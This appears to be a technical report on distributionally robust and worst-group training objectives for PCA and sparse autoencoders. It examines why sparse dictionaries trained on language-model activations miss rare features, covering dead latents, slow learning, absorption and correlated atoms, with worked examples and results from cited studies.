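# Training sparse representations for the worst-off group: distributionally robust objectives and the coverage of rare subdomains

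## Average loss, worst-group loss and sparse dictionaries

Distributionally robust representation learning is the study of how to fit a compact description of data that stays accurate on the part of the data it describes worst. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data, and that average can be low even when the model reconstructs one language, region or topic badly. The subject combines two older fields, distributionally robust optimisation, which developed in operations research and statistics, and sparse coding, which reconstructs a signal from a few elements of a large dictionary. Much of the current interest comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to interpret the internal states of language models.

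### Two ways to combine the losses of groups

A representation turns an input vector $x$ into a code, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction error is the squared distance $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$. In principal component analysis (PCA), the simplest case, the code records where $x$ falls along $k$ perpendicular directions. PCA picks the directions that retain the most variance, which also give the smallest mean squared error.

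Suppose the data come from $m$ groups: hospitals, say, or the languages in a corpus. Group $g$ supplies a share $p_g$ of the $n$ examples, and $L_g(\theta)$ is the mean loss over its examples when the model has parameters $\theta$. Sorting the sum over examples by group gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i)=\sum_{g=1}^{m}p_g\,L_g(\theta).$$

Average-loss training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses $\theta$ to minimise this quantity. The weights $p_g$ affect the result even if the training code doesn't use group labels, and they reflect how much of each kind of data people happened to collect.

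Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the largest expected loss over a stated set of distributions, the uncertainty set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's work of 1958 on a newsvendor who must choose a stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. A very broad uncertainty set can make the model pessimistic, since training then guards against distributions that nobody will ever meet. For this reason Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the set out of named groups and allowed every mixture of them. Their objective, group DRO, is

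$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

where $\Delta_m$, the simplex, contains every list of $m$ non-negative weights that sum to one.

The inner maximum looks like a search over infinitely many mixtures, but it has a simple answer. Hold $\theta$ fixed, so that the group losses are just numbers. With two groups at losses 0.2 and 0.8, a mixture that gives weight $q$ to the harder group has loss $0.2+0.6q$, a straight line that peaks at $q=1$. With more groups the same thing happens at a corner of the simplex. A weighted average can never exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight sits there. So

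$$\max_{q\in\Delta_m}\sum_{g}q_g\,L_g(\theta)=\max_{g}L_g(\theta),$$

and group DRO amounts to minimising the largest group loss. The shares $p_g$ have dropped out. The minimised value is also a ceiling: if the mix of groups changes after training, the expected loss under the new mix cannot exceed it, as long as the groups themselves stay the same and the measured losses are close to the true ones.

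The corner solves the inner problem only for a fixed $\theta$, so this does not mean training on the hardest group alone. As $\theta$ changes to reduce the worst group's loss, another group's loss usually rises until the two are equal, and the optimization stops there. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two equally common domains have three coordinates each, and PCA may keep one direction. The variances along the three axes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in domain 1, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 in domain 2. Each domain's variances sum to one, so its error is one minus the variance that the chosen direction retains.

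| Direction kept | Error in domain 1 | Error in domain 2 | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis (lowest average loss) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Third axis (best for domain 2 alone) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| A blend of the first and third axes (lowest worst-group loss) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The worst-group solution captures part of both domains, whereas average-loss training misses domain 2 completely and fitting domain 2 alone misses domain 1 completely. However, the worst-group solution has a higher average error than average-loss training (0.64 instead of 0.55), and its fit to domain 1 is mediocre instead of excellent. Changing the domains' shares of the data a little would not make average-loss training capture domain 2, because its solution stays on the first axis as long as domain 1 supplies more than 40%.

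Results can be more favourable on real data. Fries and colleagues also used measurements of carbon, water and energy exchange from a worldwide network of towers, with climate regions as domains. They used a related worst-case objective, which scores each region against the best fit for that region alone. Across 20 ways of splitting the regions, the worst-case explained variance rose by a median of 25.6% on the training regions and 16.6% on regions held out of training. Average explained variance on the training regions fell by a median of 7.5%. Some theory supports the gain on unseen regions. PCA depends on the data only through their covariance, and Fries and colleagues prove that the worst-case solutions remain worst-case optimal for any new domain whose covariance is a weighted average of the training covariances (after normalisation, for some of the objectives).

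Average loss and worst-group loss favor different solutions only when the model cannot fit all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained large image and text classifiers until they fitted almost every training example, which made them close to optimal under both objectives. Low training loss on every group did not ensure good test accuracy on every group, however. Trained on 4,795 bird photographs, only 56 of which showed waterbirds against a land background, the average-loss model reached 97.3% test accuracy overall but 60.0% on its worst group. A representation with a fixed number of directions, by contrast, leaves some error even on its training data, and reducing that error for one group can increase it for another.

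### Reconstruction error in place of labels

Sagawa and colleagues worked on classification, where the loss compares a prediction with a supplied correct answer. In reconstruction, the input is its own target, so one can compute $L_g$ on raw text and use it in either formula above without changing anything else. In a recent example, *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) adds a penalty on the worst-served group, scaled by a coefficient $\lambda$, to the weighted average reconstruction error.

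Group DRO still requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. Fries and colleagues assume this is known. Methods based on conditional value at risk or tilted losses do not need this information, because they put extra weight on whichever examples have high loss.

### Sparse coding and the sparse autoencoder

PCA describes every input with the same few directions. Sparse coding keeps a much larger stock and uses a different handful for each input:

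$$x\approx\sum_{i}z_i\,d_i,\qquad\text{with most } z_i \text{ equal to zero.}$$

The vectors $d_i$ are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. There are usually more atoms than $x$ has coordinates, so many combinations of atoms can reproduce $x$. Requiring few non-zero coefficients narrows the choice.

Researchers apply this to language models because of how these models seem to store information. At every layer, the network represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector of activations. Single coordinates of that vector, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses two features that share one dimension to illustrate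 why this can work. One feature pushes the value up and the other pushes it down. If each is rarely present, they seldom occur together, and a rule that reads positive values as one feature and negative values as the other recovers both almost perfectly. The best linear rule leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. PCA is linear and can return no more directions than there are dimensions, so it is poorly suited to finding features stored this way.

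A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary and a fast method of computing the code together. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the atom that the corresponding latent adds to the reconstruction. Classical sparse coding solves a fresh optimisation problem for every input, whereas here one matrix multiplication and a threshold do the job. Training minimises

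$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The L1 penalty $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' activations, and a larger $\lambda$ makes the code sparser but the reconstruction worse. Users usually want to control L0, the average number of latents active on an input. L0 is a count that changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training, and L1 serves as a substitute. It is an imperfect substitute because it also falls when an active latent shrinks, so training pulls all activations towards zero. The network could also reduce the penalty to almost nothing without making the code sparser, by making the activations tiny and the atoms long. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of its atom. Other methods hold every atom at length one.

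Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 at $k$ and leaves squared error as the main training loss. At equal sparsity, it reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version, and the gap widened as the dictionary grew. In a third design, JumpReLU, each latent has its own learned threshold, and the number of active latents can vary from token to token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU for SAEs on three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

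These dictionaries are large but still leave a good deal out. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions made its predictions about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of the compute. So an SAE of this size still leaves more than enough error for average loss and worst-group loss to diverge.

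A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that the atoms are the features the network uses. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. The literature often calls atoms "features" too, but this report uses "latent" or "atom" for components of the SAE and "feature" only for something in the data or the network.

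### Why rare content may matter

Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond to security flaws in code, to deception, and to dangerous material such as the production of biological weapons. They warn against reading much into the existence of these latents, since a model can represent lying without lying. People could still monitor the latents to detect when a model is processing a hazardous topic, or intervene on them, but only if the latents exist. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, argue that rare concepts may be the ones that carry the risk, and that SAEs trained on general text tend to miss them because the average loss gives more weight to frequent concepts.

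The average loss barely changes when an SAE fails on a rare topic. Suppose a topic accounts for one token in ten million, and the SAE normally leaves 35% of the variance unexplained. If it leaves 100% unexplained on that topic, the average error rises by 0.65 divided by ten million, which is too little to see on a training curve. Yet for a user who monitors the model for that topic, the failure may be most of what matters. The failure need not be total, because several broader latents in combination can sometimes pick out a specific concept that has no latent of its own, as Templeton and colleagues point out. But a combination is harder to find and monitor than a single latent.

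### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they require different methods. Group DRO addresses a change in the proportions of the groups, with the examples themselves unchanged, as when an SAE trained on general web text is used on chemistry questions.

Adversarial robustness concerns single inputs, such as an image or a sentence, that an attacker alters, often very slightly, to mislead the model. Kuhn and colleagues describe close mathematical links between DRO and training against such attacks, but a representation that performs well on every group may still be vulnerable to them.

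Robust statistics deals with training data corrupted by recording errors, outliers or planted examples. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from DRO by when the distribution changes. In DRO the distribution shifts after the model is fitted, so the statistician prepares for the worst case by solving a min-max problem. In robust statistics the data are corrupted before fitting, so the statistician looks for the most favourable plausible correction of the data, which leads to a min-min problem. In practice, methods that resist corruption give less weight to examples that fit badly, whereas DRO gives them more.

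Outliers can make DRO unstable. In experiments for *DORO* (2021), researchers trained a classifier on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, by average loss and then deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss. DRO, which had been erratic on the full data, became accurate and stable. When they added new outliers by flipping 20% of the labels, DRO became erratic again. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, give an algorithm with guarantees against both outliers and distribution shift, but it covers only generalised linear models whose loss grows no faster than linearly, which excludes squared reconstruction error.

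Named groups give some protection against corrupted examples, because each example affects the objective only through its group's mean loss. This protection fails when the corruption is concentrated in one group. If half of the text labelled as a rare language is mis-encoded, that group will have the highest loss, and group DRO will use the dictionary's capacity to reconstruct the mis-encoded text.

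## Why a sparse dictionary misses rare subdomains

A dictionary has a fixed number of atoms, and average-loss training favours placing them where they most reduce the total error. A rare subdomain may therefore get none, even if each of its examples would benefit greatly from one. Training can also fail to learn rare atoms that would have lowered the average loss. Changing the objective directly addresses how the limited atoms are allocated, but only partly addresses this second failure.

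### One spare atom

In a hypothetical example, a common group supplies 99% of the data and has a reconstruction error of 0.20, while a rare group supplies 1% and has an error of 0.90. The dictionary has one unused atom, which can reduce the error of either group but not both.

| Use of the spare atom | Common group's error | Rare group's error | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
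| Left unused | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.2070 | 0.90 |
| Common group | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.1971 | 0.90 |
| Rare group | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.1990 | 0.20 |

Assigning the atom to the common group lowers the average error by $0.99\times0.01=0.0099$, and assigning it to the rare group lowers the average error by $0.01\times0.80=0.0080$. Average-loss training therefore assigns it to the common group, although the atom would reduce the error on a rare example 80 times as much as on a common one. Worst-group training assigns it to the rare group, which leaves the average error 0.0019 higher.

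The choice depends on the rare group's share $p$ of the data. The two uses of the atom improve the average equally when $0.80\,p=0.01\,(1-p)$, which gives $p=0.01/0.81$, or about 1.2%. Above that share, average-loss training also gives the atom to the rare group, so adding data from a rare subdomain can sometimes have the same effect as changing the objective.

A larger dictionary can have the same effect, because each additional atom usually helps the common group less. Suppose a second atom for the common group would lower that group's error by only another 0.005. This would reduce the average error by 0.00495, less than the 0.0080 reduction from giving the atom to the rare group, so the rare group gets it. By this reasoning, a concept should get no atom of its own if its frequency is below some threshold, and that threshold should fall as the dictionary grows.

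### When average-loss and worst-group training agree

The choice of objective matters only if no single dictionary is best for every group. Let $L_g^*$ be the lowest loss that any dictionary of the given size and sparsity can reach on group $g$. For any positive weights $w_g$,

$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_g w_g L_g^*,$$

and the two sides are equal only when $L_g(\theta)=L_g^*$ for every group. If some $\theta$ reaches all of these minima at once, then every positive weighting has exactly the same solutions, namely the joint minimisers. Raising a group's weight from 1% to 50% changes nothing.

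Joint minimisers also minimise the worst-group objective, since the largest group loss can never fall below the largest $L_g^*$. But worse dictionaries may minimise it too. If the two groups' minima are 0.10 and 0.30, a dictionary with losses of 0.25 and 0.30 has the same worst-group loss as one with losses of 0.10 and 0.30, so the objective does not penalise the unnecessary error in the easier group.

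We assume for now that the best code for each input is available, and that group $g$ gains nothing from further atoms once it has $n_g$ suitable ones. A joint minimiser then exists if the dictionary has at least $\sum_g n_g$ atoms, because it can hold a full set for every group and each input can use the atoms that suit it. A conflict over atoms can arise between groups only in a smaller dictionary.

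The number of active latents can also be limited. Without a limit, slightly more atoms than $x$ has coordinates would be enough to reproduce every vector exactly, whatever its group. With a tight limit, specialised atoms become more useful, because one atom that matches a typical combination in chemistry text can replace several general ones. Some designs also share the limit across inputs. BatchTopK, a variant of the TopK SAE, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so an extra latent active on one input leaves one fewer for the others. Groups can then compete for active latents even when there are plenty of atoms.

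### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Measurements from 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet are consistent with a threshold. Templeton and colleagues chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. To look for a concept in an SAE, they ran a prompt that named the concept and took the five latents most active on the final token. Claude then described what activates each latent, and a human judged whether any description singled out the concept. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in a proxy for the SAE's training data, which is a rough method for words with several meanings, such as "lead".

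Common concepts almost always had a latent, and very rare ones did not. In each of the three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents for an even chance of having its own.

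Templeton and colleagues tentatively connect this pattern with Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the $r$-th most common item is proportional to $1/r$. The spare-atom argument could explain the connection. If giving a concept its own atom reduced the loss by the same amount per occurrence for every concept, average-loss training with $N$ atoms would cover the $N$ most common concepts, and the rarest of these would have a frequency proportional to $1/N$.

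The measurements can't establish that a shortage of atoms is the cause, though. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's, so concepts that were rare for the SAEs were also rare for Claude, which may have represented them weakly. Weak representation doesn't seem to be the full explanation, because Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE.

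Many atoms in the largest SAE also appeared to be inactive. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million, 35% in the SAE with 4 million, and 65% in the SAE with 34 million, which left only about 12 million live. Some dead latents may have worked but fired very rarely, since a latent that fires once in a billion tokens would probably not fire in a sample of that size. But it seems unlikely that all 22 million were this rare. If most were unused, training failed to use atoms that could have lowered the average loss, and so caused part of the scarcity of atoms.

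### Slow learning and dead latents

A latent can stay dead because it receives no gradient. ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs. If a latent's input is negative on every training example, the reconstruction error gives no gradient to either its encoder weights or its atom. A latent in a TopK SAE has the same problem if it never ranks among the $k$ largest.

Live latents for rare features do receive gradients, but seldom. Suppose that a feature with direction $d^*$ is present in a fraction $\rho$ of inputs, always at strength one, and that the SAE detects it correctly. If the atom is currently $d$, the average loss from this feature is $\tfrac12\rho\,\|d-d^*\|^2$, and its gradient is $\rho\,(d-d^*)$. Under gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$, the atom's error after time $t$ is

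$$d(t)-d^*=e^{-\eta\rho t}\,\big(d(0)-d^*\big).$$

A feature that appears in 1 of every 10,000 inputs takes 100 times as long to learn as one that appears in 1 of every 100, even though the dictionary has room for both.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) extends this calculation to a whole dictionary. If frequencies fall with rank as $i^{-\alpha}$, the slowest direction among $K$ atoms takes at least $K^{\alpha}$ times as long to learn as the fastest. With 16,384 atoms and $\alpha=1$, it takes at least 16,384 times as long. Most SAE training uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. That size shrinks with the square root of the frequency, so Adam only partly offsets the slower learning of rare atoms. For a simplified version of Adam with the codes already known,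 Vafaii and colleagues prove that the corresponding ratio is at least $K^{\alpha/2}$, or 128 in the same example.

Their remedy is a natural-gradient update, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probability distribution. In the single-feature case, it divides the gradient by $\rho$, so rare and common atoms learn at the same rate. The proof holds the inferred codes fixed and requires the model's assumed frequencies and co-occurrences of latents to match those in the batch. The update doesn't move the minimum of the loss, which matters more for the choice of objective. It would help an SAE learn a rare atom that lowers the average loss, but average-loss training still wouldn't give the spare atom in the earlier example to the rare group.

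Group weights, by contrast, affect both the minimum of the loss and the speed of learning. Multiplying a rare group's loss by ten also multiplies the gradient for a feature found only in that group by ten. So if a rare group improves under group-weighted training, the weights may have shifted scarce atoms to it from other groups, or they may only have sped up the learning of its atoms. Training the average-loss SAE for longer helps to distinguish these explanations, because extra training should close a gap caused by slow learning but not one caused by a shortage of atoms.

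### Experiments with known features

Nobody knows the full list of features in a language model, so researchers test feature recovery on synthetic data. Vafaii and colleagues used SynthSAEBench to generate artificial activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with feature frequencies ranging from 0.0005 to 0.4. Each SAE also had 16,384 latents, so a shortage of latents could not explain a missing feature.

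Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It estimates the code for each input in repeated steps, and once one latent accounts for part of the input, overlapping latents lose support. It then changes the dictionary with the natural-gradient update. Vafaii and colleagues measured detection of the rarest quarter of features by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. They also tried revised recipes for three standard SAEs, with measures against dead latents, a decaying learning rate and a different target L0. The results below are averages over three runs for the standard recipes and come from single runs for the revised ones.

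| Method | F1 on rarest quarter | Dead latents | F1, revised recipe | Dead latents, revised recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 | 367 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 | 504 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 | 495 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.52 | 149 | – | – |
| Iterative inference with Adam | 0.73 | 570 | – | – |
| Matching pursuit (selects atoms one at a time) | 0.82 | 2 | – | – |
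| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 or 1 | – | – |

None of these methods used group weights, yet their scores on rare features ranged from 0.19 to 0.95. The revised recipes show how much ordinary training choices matter, but they changed several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of reviving latents. The number of dead latents is also a poor predictor of scores on rare features, since the ReLU SAE had far fewer dead latents than the revised Matryoshka SAE but a much lower F1.

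Vafaii and colleagues also divided the features into fifths by frequency and measured coverage in each, counting a feature as covered if its cosine similarity to its matched atom exceeded 0.8. The revised recipes improved recovery even among the rarest features, and BeFOND had the highest coverage and F1 in every fifth.

BeFOND changes both how the SAE computes codes and how it learns atoms, and both changes appear to help. Matching pursuit reached 0.82 without the natural-gradient update, which suggests that much of the gain comes from careful inference. In a separate comparison, the full method reached an F1 of 0.28 on rare features after 1,000 updates, while a version with the same kind of inference but ordinary gradient learning was still below that after 100,000. Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so the comparison is between complete training setups. Training took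 12 to 14 times as long as for BatchTopK.

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) directly varied how unequal the atoms' frequencies were. They generated 768-dimensional activations, each with about 60 active atoms, from dictionaries of four sizes between 3,072 and 12,288 atoms. For each size they used Zipf exponents of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. At exponent 0 all atoms are equally common, and as the exponent rises, a larger share of them are rare. The team trained six existing kinds of SAE on a million examples from each of the 16 settings, with five passes over the data and three random seeds per run.

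The existing SAEs generally recovered the atoms well when the dictionary was small and the frequencies fairly even. Recovery fell sharply as the dictionary grew and the frequencies became more unequal. Unequal frequencies were not the only cause, since size alone was enough to make recovery fail. With equally common atoms, the average cosine similarity between a TopK SAE's atoms and the true ones fell from 0.98 for the smallest dictionary to 0.18 for the largest. For a ReLU SAE, it fell from 0.98 to 0.37.

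Choi and colleagues blame much of the failure on the encoder, which computes a code in one pass. Their method, ConSDL, instead solves an optimisation problem to find the code for each input. It then re-estimates the strengths of the selected latents without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage the penalty causes. It also penalises atoms that point in similar directions and are active together. ConSDL recovered the atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with the most unequal frequencies.

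The codes have to be improved during training. When Choi and colleagues kept trained ReLU dictionaries fixed and only recomputed the codes, the correlation between recovered and true codes rose from 0.83 to 0.98 for the smallest dictionary. It rose only from 0.16 to 0.17 for the largest, whose atoms were mostly wrong.

ConSDL's loss is an average over examples, with no extra weight for rare atoms. Its success means that rare atoms can still be recovered when the dictionary is large enough and the codes are accurate. However, Choi and colleagues used favourable synthetic data, with atoms drawn in random directions and selected independently, whereas the concepts in a rare subdomain tend to occur together.

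### Accurate reconstruction with the wrong features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse theoretically, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, when an SAE recovers the features that produced its inputs. They model an input as $x=W_p f$, where $f$ lists the strengths of the true features and $W_p$ packs them into fewer dimensions. Their SAE has no bias and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. For certain regular arrangements of the features, such as opposite pairs, they show the encoder matrix $W_p^{\top}$ minimises the reconstruction loss, up to reordering the latents and adding unused ones.

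This optimal SAE can still give the wrong features. In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, and the other two push a shared dimension in opposite directions, so the input is $(0.5,\,1.0-0.8)=(0.5,\,0.2)$. The SAE returns latents of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These reproduce the input exactly, even though the second feature has shrunk to a fifth of its strength and the third has vanished. Raising the weight on this example's group would have no effect because its reconstruction error is already zero.

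The problem disappears when features are extremely sparse. Cui and colleagues prove that, as the chance of any given feature being present approaches zero, the optimal SAE recovers all the features, provided that it has enough latents and no two features point in partly the same direction. In that limit, an input almost never contains two features at once, so they can't cancel. This result is consistent with the evidence that SAEs miss rare features, because Cui and colleagues assume that all features are equally rare, whereas the rare subdomain in the spare-atom example is harmed by being rarer than other data that need the same atoms.

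For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\Gamma\,(x-\hat{x})\big\|_2^2,\qquad \Gamma=\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\ldots).$$

Cui and colleagues' weights $\gamma_j$ apply to the coordinates of the input vector and are smaller for coordinates that mix more features. Unlike in group DRO, every example gets the same weights, whatever its group. The weights could favour a rare subdomain only if its features lay mainly in coordinates with large weights.

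Absorption is another failure that reconstruction error can hide. Suppose one latent responds to drugs in general and another to a rare sedative. A mention of the sedative should activate both. But if the sedative's atom also includes the general drug direction, the SAE can leave the drug latent inactive and use one fewer latent. The reconstruction remains accurate, but someone who monitors the drug latent will miss the sedative. Choi and colleagues cite work that links both absorption and dead atoms to one-pass encoders. The sparsity pressure also encourages absorption, because the absorbed code uses fewer latents for the same reconstruction. Weighting reconstruction error by group does not directly discourage absorption, so a later section treats the scoring of a finished dictionary separately from its training loss.

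### Correlated atoms

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that correlated atoms are the main cause of dead latents and that a lack of varied data does not fully explain them. If two atoms point in nearly the same direction, either can represent an input with almost the same L1 penalty. A tiny change in the input can then switch the best code from one atom to the other. A one-layer encoder cannot easily reproduce such jumps, and a latent that it leaves inactive stops receiving gradients.

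Chaudhry and colleagues tested the effect of correlation using 1,024 artificial atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 active in each example. When the atoms were uncorrelated, all the methods worked reasonably well. When the researchers added a shared direction to every atom, so that pairs had a typical cosine similarity of about 0.9, a TopK SAE with 16 active latents lost 97.7% of its latents. This is good evidence that correlation can make a dictionary lose latents. But the experiment didn't vary frequency, so it can't show whether correlation or frequency matters more.

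Vafaii and colleagues provide partial support. They held the features' frequencies fixed and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the features to overlap more. The number of dead latents in a JumpReLU SAE rose from 0 to about 1,235 out of 4,096. However, an SAE with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty had no dead latents at any dimension, which counts somewhat against an account that attributes so much to the L1 penalty.

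Chaudhry and colleagues' remedy replaces the ordinary sparsity penalty with

$$\lambda_1\sum_i w_i\,|z_i|+\lambda_2\|z\|_2^2 .$$

The squared term makes it cheaper to share an activation between two similar atoms than to load it all on one. Splitting an activation of size $a$ equally gives a cost proportional to $2(a/2)^2=a^2/2$, compared with $a^2$ for a single latent. The adaptive weight $w_i$ depends on $\bar z_i$, a running average of the latent's activation over all inputs:

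$$w_i=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\Big(\frac{\bar z_{\text{ref}}}{\bar z_i+\epsilon}\Big)^{\gamma},\;w_{\min},\;w_{\max}\right).$$

Here $\bar z_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of these averages for the most active latents, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and "clip" keeps the weight between its two limits. For their larger dictionaries, Chaudhry and colleagues set $\gamma=0.5$ and limits of 0.01 and 10. They start training with equal weights and gradually introduce the adaptive ones to avoid eliminating latents too early.

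The adaptive weights seem to disadvantage rare subdomains. A latent whose average activation is a hundredth of the reference level gets a weight of about $\sqrt{100}=10$, the maximum. Its average may be low only because its topic is rare, even if it fires strongly whenever the topic appears. The formula for $w_i$ penalises less active latents more strongly, although Chaudhry and colleagues write that their method does the opposite and so brings underused latents into play. The squared term more plausibly explains the more even use of latents that they observed.

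On language models, the method usually reduced the number of dead latents but made reconstruction somewhat worse. Chaudhry and colleagues compared it with TopK on Pythia 70M, a small open model, using dictionaries of 4,096 latents, and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using dictionaries of 131,072 latents.

| Model and approximate L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive |
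|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Pythia 70M, 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The loss of explained variance on Llama is large, and the comparison with TopK favors the new method because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every SAE without the usual measures for reviving dead latents. In Vafaii and colleagues' synthetic tests, revised recipes that included such measures removed most of the dead latents from all three standard SAEs. Chaudhry and colleagues also did not measure which concepts the additional live latents represented, so the lower counts of dead latents are not evidence of better coverage of rare topics.

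They accept that correlation is only part of the explanation. Many latents stayed dead on Llama even with the adaptive penalty, which they suggest may be because training was too short to activate highly specialised ones. The Llama dictionaries were trained on about 400 million tokens, in which a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens would appear only about 40 times.

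## Choosing the loss by which each group is judged

Worst-group training compares one number per group, and so far that number has been the mean reconstruction error. Some data are harder to compress than others, though. A group whose variance spreads over many directions has a high error under any small model, so an objective that compares raw errors may keep giving it capacity that hardly helps. One correction divides each group's error by the group's variance. Another subtracts $L_g^*$, the lowest error that a model of the same size could reach on that group alone. This lowest error is the group's floor, and the remainder is its regret:

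$$\text{regret}_g(\theta)=L_g(\theta)-L_g^*.$$

### One direction for two groups

PCA is simple enough to work out what each choice does. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the data and group B 10%. Both have mean zero in two dimensions, with covariance matrices

$$\Sigma_A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The model may keep one direction. Let $c$ be the squared cosine of the angle between that direction and the first axis, so that $c=1$ means the first axis and $c=0$ the second. The direction captures $4c+(1-c)$ of A's total variance of 5, and $4c+5(1-c)$ of B's total of 9. The errors are what is left:

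$$L_A=4-3c,\qquad L_B=4+c.$$

A's floor is 1, at $c=1$, and B's floor is 4, at $c=0$.

| Criterion | $c$ | Errors (A, B) | Share of variance lost (A, B) | Regrets (A, B) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1 | 1, 5 | 20%, 56% | 0, 1 | 1.40 |
| Worst raw error | 0 | 4, 4 | 80%, 44% | 3, 0 | 4.00 |
| Worst share of variance lost | 0.5 | 2.5, 4.5 | 50%, 50% | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.70 |
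| Worst regret | 0.75 | 1.75, 4.75 | 35%, 53% | 0.75, 0.75 | 2.05 |

B's error is at least as large as A's in every direction, so minimizing the raw criterion fits the direction to B alone. Compared with average-loss training, this raises A's error by three units and lowers B's by one. B's error of 5 at $c=1$ overstates how badly B is served, because 4 of those units are its floor, which no single direction can reduce.

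Dividing by the variance removes differences in scale, but B still has the flatter spectrum, and even its best direction loses 44% of its variance. A group might even consist of noise with equal variance in 100 directions, in which case any single direction loses 99% of the variance. This group would probably have the worst share of variance lost under every model, so the other groups' losses would not affect the criterion until they also reached 99%. The noise group's regret is always zero, so it does not affect a regret criterion.

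Regret also penalises unnecessary error in the easier group, which the raw criterion ignores. In the previous section's example, losses of 0.25 and 0.30 give a worst regret of 0.15, while losses at the floors of 0.10 and 0.30 give a worst regret of zero. If one model can reach every group's floor, minimising the worst regret finds such a model.

A bound on the worst regret gives a guarantee for new mixtures of the groups. For any weights $q$,

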